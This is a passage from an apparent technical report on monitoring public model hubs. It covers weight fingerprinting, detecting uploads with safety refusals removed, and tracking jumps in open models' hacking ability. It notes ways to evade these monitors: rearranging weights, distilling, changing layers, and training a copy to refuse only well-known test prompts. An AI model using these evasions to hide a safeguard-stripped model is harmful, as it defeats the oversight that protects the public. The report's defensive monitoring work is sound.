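A result near 1 means the weights are almost the same apart from overall scale, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on a version of the base model Mistral-7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight. The program read 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file. The compressed copy scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, so repackaging alone doesn't hide a model's family.

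The program combines the four signals into a probability that the models are related. If it can't compute one signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, which pulls the result toward "no match". It returns one of eight verdicts: exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, same lineage (for heavier retraining), likely merge, same family but unresolved, no match, or insufficient evidence. A positive verdict requires a probability of at least 90%. Between 50% and 90%, the program reports a possible family connection without naming a parent.

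Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious thresholds because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, which makes sense in a dispute over who copied whose model. Missed matches matter more when monitoring for dangerous models, so operators should have a person review unresolved matches with listed base models instead of discarding them.

### Recovering the ingredients of a merge

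A merge may inherit dangerous traits from any of its parents, so analysts need to know what went into it. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average. If y stands for the merge's sampled weights and x₁, x₂ and so on for those of its possible parents, then:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the proportions α add up to 1

modelDNA looks for the proportions that leave the smallest sum of squared errors, a method called constrained least squares. The difficulty is that the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base model and are nearly identical, so many different mixtures fit almost equally well. Requiring the proportions to add up to 1 lets the program subtract the base model, x₀, from everything:

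y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Subtracting the base model's weights leaves only the changes from fine-tuning, which tend to differ greatly between parents. Suppose three weights are (10, 20, 30) in the base model, (10.2, 20, 30) in parent A, (10, 20.4, 30) in parent B and (10.14, 20.12, 30) in the merge. After subtraction, A is (0.2, 0, 0), B is (0, 0.4, 0) and the merge is (0.14, 0.12, 0). Since 0.14 is 70% of 0.2 and 0.12 is 30% of 0.4, the merge is 70% A and 30% B.

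On a real merge of three models, modelDNA estimated the proportions at 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, close to the 36%, 34% and 30% that the merge's maker had published. It still labeled the result ambiguous, because adding more parents explained only 22% of what the best single parent left unexplained. The program requires 30%, since a fine-tune that isn't a merge can reach about 25% by chance.

The method also depends on having the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent out of the candidates, the program assigned 44% to one of its grandparents. An analyst could easily mistake that figure for part of a recipe.

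### Accuracy and cost

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose parents the original developers had documented, comparing each one with eight possible base models. Thirteen of the 15 counted toward the main score, and the program ranked the correct parent first for all of them. It produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families.

The other two models exposed known gaps in the program. The developer of one had enlarged it from 32 layers to 48, and the program returned "no match" even though the model descended from one of the candidates. The other used a compression format that the program can't unpack, so the program returned no verdict.

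In one of the 13 successes, the program found the correct parent of a lightly fine-tuned model but misclassified the model as a quantized copy, because the two models' weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Removing a model's refusals can also take very little training, so a monitor that ignored every "quantized copy" as harmless repackaging could miss a model whose safeguards had been removed.

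Two computers could run modelDNA on 1,000 uploads a day, assuming each model has about 7 billion weights and takes two minutes, for a total of about 33 machine-hours. modelDNA would read 100 to 300 gigabytes, compared with about 15,000 gigabytes to download the models in full. Covering all 2,850 daily uploads on Hugging Face would take about 95 machine-hours, or four computers, though larger models with more layers would take longer.

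False matches are a bigger obstacle than cost. If the true error rate per comparison is e, the chance of no errors in 107 independent comparisons is (1 − e)¹⁰⁷. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 2.8%, so the test can't rule out an error rate of nearly 2.8% with 95% confidence. modelDNA's database contains 37 base models, so an upload unrelated to any of them has a 1 − (1 − e)³⁷ chance of at least one false match.

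| False-match rate per comparison | Unrelated uploads with a false match, 37 base models | Same, 5 base models | Error-free comparisons needed to support this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 65% | 13% | 107 |
| 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.5% | About 3,000 |
| 0.027% | 1% | 0.14% | About 11,000 |

In the worst case that the test allows, about 650 of 1,000 unrelated uploads would be falsely matched. The true figure is probably far lower, because the highest-scoring unrelated pair reached a probability of 66%, below the 90% threshold, and the program doesn't match models with different numbers of layers. But the 107 comparisons reused a small group of models, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent ones. Errors could also cluster, since one upload could falsely match several related base models.

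The program may also miss some matches, since finding 13 of 13 parents is consistent with a true success rate as low as 79%. Most of the test models had around 7 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest open models. Before relying on the program, a monitor's operators should add fingerprints of every base model on their watchlist and test the program on known derivatives of those models.

### Later methods and the problem of many candidates

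*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the errors that build up when an upload is compared with many possible parents. Its method tests whether the closest candidate is closer to the upload than chance would explain, given how close all the candidates are. If it is, the method sets that candidate aside as a likely ancestor and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate passes. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both 96% of the time and selected 2.1 models on average. An older method that judged candidates one by one did badly with 50 because a single false match was enough to flag a model.

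The formal guarantee covers only the risk of missing true ancestors. It doesn't limit how many unrelated models the method selects, although few appeared in the tests. Analysts also have to run every model, because the method compares the models' answers to as many as 100,000 prompts. Qiu and colleagues tested it on models with up to 3 billion weights. For monitoring, the method makes more sense as a second check on a few important cases than as a screen for every upload.

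*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in direct weight comparison by matching layers between models of different depth. It also introduced the spectral signal that modelDNA uses. In tests on 55 pairs of models, direct comparison gave a similarity of zero between Llama 2 and two much smaller models that developers had cut out of it, while the spectral method gave about 0.9. However, the spectral method also gave one unrelated model a score of 0.5. A monitor could use this method on uploads with an unusual number of layers, where modelDNA returns "no match".

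*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test for whether two models share an ancestor. The test multiplies the tables at the entrance and exit of each block in a model. Reordering the block's internal parts changes both tables but not their product. The test then removes a pattern common to all trained models of this type and compares what remains. It correctly distinguished three relatives of LLaMA-2 from seven unrelated models with the same design. It works only on models of equal depth and width, and it can't show which of two related models came first. The paper also explains that with n independent unrelated models for comparison, such a test can support a false-match rate no lower than 1 / (n + 1). Seven models support a rate no lower than one in eight, and a rate of 1% would require 99 models.

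*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses more than 110 pairs of models to distinguish those that share a base, those that belong to the same series in different sizes, and those with independent origins. It reports that the spread of weights by layer, modelDNA's primary signal, often fails to distinguish the last two groups. The paper's own measure separates those groups better and could help an analyst place an unlabeled model of unfamiliar size, but membership in a series doesn't prove that one model was made from another.

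### What fingerprints cannot see

A distilled model shares no weights with the model it learned from, so the two are unrelated under Thakur and Khoury's definition. Analysts have to test the new model directly to find out how much skill it acquired from the original.

Someone can disguise a model's origin from some measurements by rearranging its weights without changing any of its answers. In a test by Wang and colleagues, direct comparison gave a rearranged copy of Llama 2 a similarity of only 0.39 to the original, while the spectral method gave 0.98. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce such a large disagreement between the two signals, so a gap like this is a reason to examine the upload more closely. But other published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers once considered robust.

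Changes in architecture make a model's origins harder to trace, even when nobody is trying to hide them. Developers remove layers to make models cheaper to run and add layers to make them stronger. Adapters also need separate treatment because an analyst can't compare them directly with base models, but can use the dimensions of an adapter's tables to narrow down which base models it fits.

A "no match" result therefore doesn't show that an upload is safe. A monitor should record separately how many uploads it compared and found unrelated, how many it couldn't read, and how many it never examined. Combining these counts would make its coverage look much better than it is.

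### Grouping copies into one event

Once analysts know how uploads are related, they can combine many repositories into a few cases. Suppose a monitor finds 20 repositories in ten days, all connected to one listed base model:

| Repositories | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 altered copy | The fingerprint matches the base model, but the weights differ | Open a case |
| 3 re-uploads, two of them on other hubs | The weight files have the same hashes as the altered copy | Add them to the case |
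| 12 compressed versions | The descriptions name the altered copy, and the fingerprints are consistent with it | Add them to the case; send a separate alert if one runs on a cheaper class of machine |
| 1 merge | About 60% of it comes from the altered copy | Open a second, linked case |
| 3 compressed versions with no stated parent | The fingerprints fit both the base model and the altered copy | Test how they respond before assigning them |

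The monitor now has two cases and three open questions instead of 20 alerts. It adds the altered copy's fingerprint to its database and groups later uploads by comparing them with both the altered copy and the original base model.

The last row in the table is difficult because, as Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge, the rounding errors from compression to 4 bits per weight or less can be as large as the changes from light fine-tuning. The cosine then can't show whether someone compressed the original or the altered copy. An analyst might be able to tell by applying their arithmetic for merges and treating the unknown file as a mixture of the two. A result near 100% would point to the altered copy. Rounding errors should mostly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of samples, but they didn't test the method for this purpose. Until someone does, a short test of the model's answers is the safer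 way to decide.

Grouping copies also corrects the date of an event. If a copy appeared on ModelScope on March 1 and on Hugging Face on March 9, the event began on March 1, so an alert on March 10 came nine days late instead of one.

Wrongly merging two cases can hide a new and more capable model inside a case that everyone considers closed, which is worse than the time an analyst wastes when one case is wrongly split in two. When the evidence is unclear and the base model is dangerous, analysts should therefore keep the cases separate.

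## Testing whether safeguards have been removed

A weight fingerprint can show that an upload descends from a dangerous base model and that someone has changed its weights, but not whether the changed model still refuses harmful requests. The surest way to find out is to run the model and give it such requests, but this is too slow for a whole hub. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* puts the time to install one model at ten minutes or more. At that rate, just installing Hugging Face's 2,850 daily uploads would keep about 20 machines busy around the clock.

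Analysts therefore need to run cheap checks first and save expensive ones for the few models that matter. The costs below are rough estimates for a model with about 8 billion weights.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read labels and descriptions | Models whose uploaders advertise the change | Unlabeled models; false claims | A second or less |
| Infer from related models and datasets | Poorly described models with a revealing parent or training set | Models that list neither; safeguards lost by accident | Seconds, once the graph exists |
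| Short refusal test | Models that plainly answer what their parent refuses | Whether the answers are any use | About 15 minutes |
| Full test with a capability check | Models that give usable answers and have kept their skills | Skills that the test doesn't cover | Several hours, plus human review |

The last two steps cost far more for the strongest models. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so analysts have to rent a large server just to load it.

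### Labels and descriptions

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 repositories by searching names, tags and descriptions up to September 9, 2025, for terms ranging from "uncensored" to "roleplay". Many harmless character-chat models also use the word "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models whose safeguards nobody altered.

Hugging Face's "not for all audiences" mark helps little in finding uncensored models. Of the 11,598 models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified as uncensored, only 16.5% carried it. On a set of labeled examples, a language model that read the models' descriptions classified 85% of them correctly, compared with 74% for searching the descriptions for keywords.

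### Inferring a model's status from its relatives

Some uploaders don't mention safeguards but do name a parent model or training dataset. UFinder, the program used in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, uses these connections. Its developers collected 17,104 text models and 1,309 associated datasets from Hugging Face and arranged them in a graph, with arrows from each model or dataset to anything made from it.

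The researchers then labeled 1,218 of the points as uncensored models, drawing them from a directory's list and from models tagged "uncensored". They labeled another 1,218 as "censored" because two reviewers agreed that the models' descriptions claimed safety training. They also labeled 171 datasets according to whether they contained harmful material, had their examples of refusal removed, or had gone through safety filtering.

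UFinder turns each point's description and list of parents into a long list of numbers. A neural network then combines the numbers of neighboring points:

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is the list of numbers for neighbor u, W is a table of learned values, and αᵥᵤ is the weight the network gives to that neighbor. The weights add up to 1. The network uses the result, h′ᵥ, to calculate the probability that model v is uncensored. Training adjusts W and the rule that sets the weights until the predictions fit the labeled points, and the network then classifies the rest.

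Suppose, for simplicity, that each neighbor has one score instead of thousands of numbers. A model has a blank description, but its page lists a parent that scores 0.9 for "uncensored" and a dataset that scores 0.7. If the parent gets 60% of the weight and the dataset 40%, the model scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82, and UFinder would classify it as uncensored.

UFinder marked 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored. When the researchers repeatedly held back part of the labeled set for testing, it classified 98.9% of those models correctly. It is probably less accurate on real uploads, because the labels came largely from tags and descriptions that UFinder also takes as input. The censored examples also all came from official organizations, so it may have partly learned to distinguish company pages from hobbyist pages.

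UFinder also started from a pool chosen mostly by label, since searches for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" produced 15,732 of the 17,104 models. The results therefore show that relationships help to sort candidates, but they are much weaker evidence that relationships help to find models nobody has labeled.

Although Meta had given Llama-3.2-1B safety training, the program marked it as uncensored, apparently because its description warned about unpredictable output. The program also made mistakes on entries with neither a description nor any stated relatives. A monitor could reduce the second kind of error by using weight fingerprints, instead of uploaders' claims, to identify which models are related.

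### What a check of 84 models can show

To check the results, the researchers put 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models that UFinder had marked as uncensored, and concluded that all 84 were. If the 84 had been a simple random sample, UFinder's precision (the share of marked models that are in fact uncensored) would be at least 96.5% with 95% confidence. At 96.5%, about 400 of the 11,598 marked models would be errors.

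However, the researchers drew 12 models from each of four groups, defined by how the models were made, and then added those models' parents. One group, compressed copies, makes up three-quarters of all the models found. Labeling 12 out of 12 compressed copies correctly is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 78% for that group, which would mean about 1,900 mislabeled copies.

The check provides almost no evidence about recall, because recall depends on how many of the models UFinder rejected lack safeguards. The researchers tested 22 models marked as censored, but these were parents of the sampled models, not a random sample of the 5,506 rejects. If analysts tested 200 random rejects and found 10 without safeguards, they could estimate that UFinder had missed about 275 models, which would put recall at roughly 98% within the graph. They would need another sample to cover the hundreds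 of thousands of models outside the graph.

In the tests, compressed copies answered 68% of harmful requests, and the models they were made from answered 72%. Because the copies behave much like those models, analysts can usually test one altered model and spot-check its compressed versions, which avoids most of the work.

### What altered models answer

The clearest published comparison is in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Model size made no consistent difference, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as others several times larger.

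The 80% figure doesn't apply to all 8,608 repositories because the 20 models were not a random sample. A script chose them, favoring large and recent models from different families. The figure for unaltered models also depends heavily on one of the five, a DeepSeek model that complied with 39% of the requests. Without it, the average falls to about 14%.

These results suggest that the illustrative cutoffs in the case definition for safeguard-removed copies are too strict. If a copy must answer at least 80% of the requests, perhaps half of the altered models in this test would not qualify. If its parent must answer fewer than 20%, no copy of the DeepSeek model could qualify.

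A better rule would use only requests that the parent refuses. Analysts could put 200 requests to the parent three times each and keep those it refuses every time. Suppose 160 remain, and the altered copy gives substantive answers to 112. The copy has lost 70% (112 / 160) of the refusals the test could measure. A cutoff of 50% would be a reasonable starting point, and analysts could adjust it after testing models whose history they know.

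### Choosing the requests

An overall compliance rate depends heavily on what the testers ask. In the UFinder tests, uncensored models answered 89% of malware requests but only 40% of requests for adult content. The same models would therefore look far more dangerous in a test made up of malware requests than in one made up of requests for adult content.

The 50 requests in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cover violations of European and Chinese rules as well as serious crimes. One asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which is illegal in China but doesn't threaten a hospital's security. A monitor concerned with cyberattacks and weapons needs requests from those fields and should report the results for each field separately.

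Public test sets create another problem, because people may have used the same requests when they altered the model. For this reason, the survey used new requests, which a language model drafted and the author edited. To escape notice, an uploader could also train a copy to refuse the best-known test requests and answer everything else. Analysts should keep some requests private and replace them regularly.

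The test also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Some people modify a model because it refuses too many of these. If the modified version answers them but still refuses requests for malware, its safeguards are intact.

### Deciding what counts as an answer

A short refusal test can be simple. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used 100 harmful requests and cut off each answer at 100 tokens, or about 75 words. Another language model labeled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and the researchers compared its labels with a search for typical refusal phrases. Such a test produces at most 10,000 tokens, so loading the model takes most of the 15 minutes.

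The first 75 words of a response often show whether the model is refusing, but rarely whether its answer is useful. Some models begin with a warning and then provide everything the user asked for. Models that reason at length before answering may not have reached the answer within 75 words.

Searching for refusal phrases can both overcount and undercount compliance. The UFinder tests counted a reply as compliance if it contained none of 227 refusal phrases. This rule would count gibberish as compliance and a complete answer with an apology attached as a refusal. The researchers therefore also had two language models score each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Replies from the uncensored models averaged more than 4, and those from the censored models averaged less than 2.

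Clear rules for borderline replies help both people and automated judges. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as compliance if it gives the harmful content after a disclaimer or within a fictional story, and as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the specifics. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counts such vague replies as partial compliance and includes them in the 80%, so the same model could score quite differently in the two tests.

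It also makes sense to record refusal and harm separately, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does. When a model in that study received unsafe requests without any special prompting, a classifier labeled only 62% of the replies that weren't refusals as harmful. The harmful label also covered replies that merely started to comply or repeated the request.

### How far to trust an automated judge

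No team could read every reply, so language models have to judge them, and the choice of model matters. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compared five language models' judgments with its author's hand labels for 300 replies. On whether a reply complied, GPT-5 agreed with the author 99.7% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 94.3% and Llama 3.3 70B 68.3%.

If a judge is right with probability a, and errs equally often on answers and refusals, the difference that it measures between two models shrinks:

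measured difference = true difference × (2a − 1)

If the true difference is 61 percentage points, a judge that is right 94.3% of the time would measure about 54 points, which is still a clear result. A judge that is right 68.3% of the time would measure only 22 and might miss real cases.

GPT-5's near-perfect score measures its agreement with one person, who also refined the judge's instructions through trial and error. A second human labeler would show whether other people read the replies the same way. For the most dangerous subjects, an open model such as gpt-oss-120b has an advantage because analysts can run it on their own machines without sending harmful text to an outside company.

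Two further precautions take little effort. Analysts should use the chat format that each model expects, because a model may answer strangely or stop refusing when its input lacks the usual markers. They should also send each request more than once, since many models vary their answers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* collected eight replies to each request. Using more requests also makes the result more precise. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and with 200 the margin is about half that.

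### The full test

The case definition includes a capability condition because altering a model can damage it, and the effects of altering it are less predictable in very large models. Even an accurate label such as "uncensored" therefore doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that attackers can have a model that is both capable and free of safeguards. In its tests, 2.6% of the altered models' replies were nonsense and 0.6% were errors. These rates rule out severe damage to the models in most cases, but a model could still write fluent instructions that don't work. The study did not measure how well the altered models performed dangerous tasks.

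*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, free software for testing open models, measures refusal rates, writing quality, and biochemical and cyber capabilities together. A monitor running a full test should also measure refusals, answer quality and capability together. It should let the model finish its answers, have an expert check a sample, and run the capability test that put the parent model on the watchlist.

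The case definition's example requirement, that a copy keep 90% of its parent's score, works poorly for the strongest models. A copy that scores 15% below an exceptional model would fail it but could still be more dangerous than anything else available. The requirement should instead be that the copy's score remains above the watchlist threshold. Analysts should run these tests on computers with no internet connection, and keep the scores but not the most hazardous answers.

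### Models that never refused, or stopped by accident

Some models have no safeguards to remove. The most downloaded entry on UFinder's list of uncensored models, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release without moderation. It belongs on the list because the researchers' definition covers any model that lacks safeguards, but its presence is not evidence of how often people remove them. If a parent model refuses only a dozen of 200 requests, there are too few refusals for the test. Analysts should then record that there was little to remove and send an alert about the original model if it is capable enough.

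Safeguards can also disappear during ordinary fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several studies in which harmless examples from standard training sets weakened a model's refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), two models became substantially less safe after training on school math problems, and even less safe after training on harmful material. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that directs a model toward refusal, and that this explains why refusals are fragile and why developers can recover them.

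The first two steps in the sequence will almost always miss these models, because nothing in the description or the training data looks suspicious. A monitor should therefore run the short test on every fine-tune of a listed base model, or on a random sample if there are too many to test. An uploader who removed the safeguards by accident may be willing to replace the files, so it is worth messaging them privately before reporting the model to the hub.

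### False claims and legitimate uses

Uploaders may also label a model "uncensored" when its safeguards are largely intact, because the label attracts downloads. Such a model will refuse about as often as its parent, so the short test will usually identify it. Analysts should record these uploads to track how many labels in a catalog are wrong.

Many altered models serve ordinary purposes. The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by Michigan Public, notes that models without guardrails can be useful as well as dangerous. The UFinder researchers found 229 open-source applications on GitHub that used models on their list. Most had harmless purposes, such as processing documents or providing a voice assistant, and the researchers classed 14 as malicious. The list includes unaltered models, such as Mistral's, so some of these applications may not use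 models with safeguards removed.

Security work is harder to classify. Uploaders described 413 of the models as suited to offensive cybersecurity, which could mean testing a client's network with permission or attacking a network without it. A refusal test can't distinguish the two. The uploader's purpose should affect how analysts approach the uploader and what they ask the hub to do, but it doesn't change the status of a case.

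### Suspected, probable or confirmed

The table below combines the evidence. Each row assumes that the upload is public and that its apparent base model is on the watchlist.

| Evidence | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The label claims that safeguards are gone | Suspected | Take a fingerprint and run the short test |
| There is no such label, but the stated parent or training data points to removal | Suspected | Take a fingerprint and run the short test |
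| An unlabeled model answers requests that its parent refuses | Suspected | Take a fingerprint |
| Any of the above, the files are complete, and the fingerprint shows altered weights from the listed model | Probable | Run the full test |
| The case is probable, the copy gives substantive answers to at least half of the requests that its parent always refuses, and its capability score is still above the watchlist threshold | Confirmed | Send the alert, whatever the uploader intended |
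| The copy answers, but its capability score has fallen below the threshold | Not a case: damaged copy | Record it and watch for repaired versions |
| The label claims removal, but the copy refuses about as often as its parent | Not a case: false claim | Record it and retest a sample with new requests |
| The parent refuses too little for a comparison | Not a removal case | Assess the base model itself |

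A very large model may stay in the "probable" row for days while analysts find a server that can run it. If its parent is among the most dangerous models on the list, analysts should warn defenders before they finish the full test.

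## Detecting jumps in dangerous capability

The danger of an altered copy depends mainly on its base model's skill, so analysts also need to notice when open models become much better at a dangerous task. Nearly every new release improves on the last, so a higher score alone doesn't justify an alert. A jump is an increase too large for the recent trend or normal variation in test results to explain.

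### Choosing models and tests

Judging by the price of one government test, a small team could afford to run serious capability tests on every leading open release and a few dozen derivatives a year. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in 74 hours of running time and put the usage fees at $679, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack.

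Analysts should begin with open models near the top of a general index, because models with broad ability usually have some hacking skill. They should add any model whose developer reports unusually good results in a hazardous field, any fine-tune made for such a field, and the best model that runs on each class of cheaper hardware.

One type of test isn't enough to detect a jump in dangerous capability, because a model can do better on some types than on others. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested the model on short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. GLM-5.2 did best on the short tasks.

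A model can also be good at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them. In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two narrow tests had put GLM-5.2 level with leading American models. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, announced that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". But when CAISI tested the ability to build attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. An alert about a general jump in hacking skill, based on the early reports, would have been wrong.

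### How AISI compared open and closed models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most detailed public comparison. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, chosen because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it came out, on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen tasks suited technically minded beginners, 25 suited people with one to three years of security experience, 19 suited people with three to ten years, and eight required an expert. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

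GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also had the models attack simulated computer networks on their own. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

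From these results, AISI concluded that open models trailed the leading models by 4 to 7 months in hacking skill, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

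AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

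The open models were cheaper to run. One full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt independently had a 1-in-50 chance of success, 71 attempts would have about a 76% chance of at least one success. Comparing models on a single attempt therefore understates the danger of cheap ones.

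Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 2% to 40%.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Others have measured the lag differently. Lyptus Research rated models by how long their tasks would take a human expert, according to The Decoder. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated the lag from general benchmark scores collected by the company Artificial Analysis.

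| Source | Open model tested | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Releases from January to September | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models | General | About 3 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Leading models | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
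| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, whereas Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, so the table doesn't support a simple rule such as "open models are further behind in hacking". The two groups used different tests and mostly different models.

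Raschka compared Kimi only with closed models that the public can use. The measured lag could be longer if the comparison included models that developers offer only to selected customers, such as Mythos.

Converting scores into months is also complicated, because the lag depends on how quickly closed models were improving over the relevant period as well as on how far apart the models are. Epoch AI equated about 7 points on its general index with three months in October 2025, and 8 points with four months the following May, so the lag grew by a month though the gap in points barely changed.

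Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI scored the open model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Averages over several models are therefore more reliable than a lag calculated from one pair.

The first model to cross a threshold may have done so partly because of a lucky test run. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, calls this a winner's curse and points out that it could favor closed models, because testers usually run more of them. Testing ten closed models and two open ones gives the closed group more chances of an early lucky result, which makes open models' lag look longer.

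### Why a past lag does not forecast the next one

AISI warns that its July results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Suppose, for example, that open and closed models both improve by 10 points a month, and open models are four months, or 40 points, behind. If a closed model then jumps 70 points above its trend, open models have 110 points to make up. That would take 11 months at their usual pace, but they could catch up much sooner if they also jump.

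In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skill. A defender who added this to a four-month lag for open models would have expected one to catch up after 11 months. GLM-5.3 caught up after about five months in building attacks, though not in everything.

The date assigned to a lag also matters. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which reached one score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. That lag could be dated to September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or to when R1 caught up. Analysts who use the earlier date can't know today's lag until an open model matches today's best closed one. If they average only the cases where an open model has caught up, they also leave out the slowest cases and underestimate the typical lag.

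The spread of past estimates is more useful for planning than their average. Defenders who can finish urgent work within three months of a closed model's jump would have been ready under every estimate in the table, while those who need six months would have been late under several.

### Separating a jump from the trend

Before analysts can fit a trend, they need to put scores from different tests on one scale. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. On CAISI's scale, a model with ability a completes a task of difficulty d with probability

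p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a) / 400))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. If its ability is 400 points higher, its odds of success are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

Suppose, for example, that the best open models scored 1,000, 1,110, 1,190, 1,310 and 1,390 at three-month intervals. The best-fitting line rises by about 33 points a month and predicts a score of 1,461 two months after the last release. Analysts can then calculate a range that should contain the next model's score 95% of the time if the trend continues:

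predicted score ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here, s measures how far scores typically fall from the line (11 points), n is the number of models, x is the new model's release date, x̄ is the average of the earlier dates xᵢ, and t is a multiplier that equals 3.18 for five models. The range runs from about 1,413 to 1,510. A new model that scored 1,490 would set a record but still be on trend. One that scored 1,560 would be a jump, about three months ahead of the trend.

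The shaded band around the trend in CAISI's charts shows where the true trend line might lie, not where individual models are likely to fall. The band narrows as more models enter the calculation, but individual models continue to scatter, so an ordinary new model can fall outside it.

A combined scale can also hide a jump in one skill. If a model becomes much better at building attacks and no better at anything else, its average may stay close to the trend. Analysts should therefore also plot each important test separately.

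### GLM-5.3 as a worked example

Four organizations have reported ExploitBench results that help show how much GLM-5.3 improved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's own figures. Scores are percentages of the maximum, with partial credit for attacks that partly succeed.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
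| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61%, using the best of three tries |
| UK AISI / CAISI | 24% | Not tested |
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |

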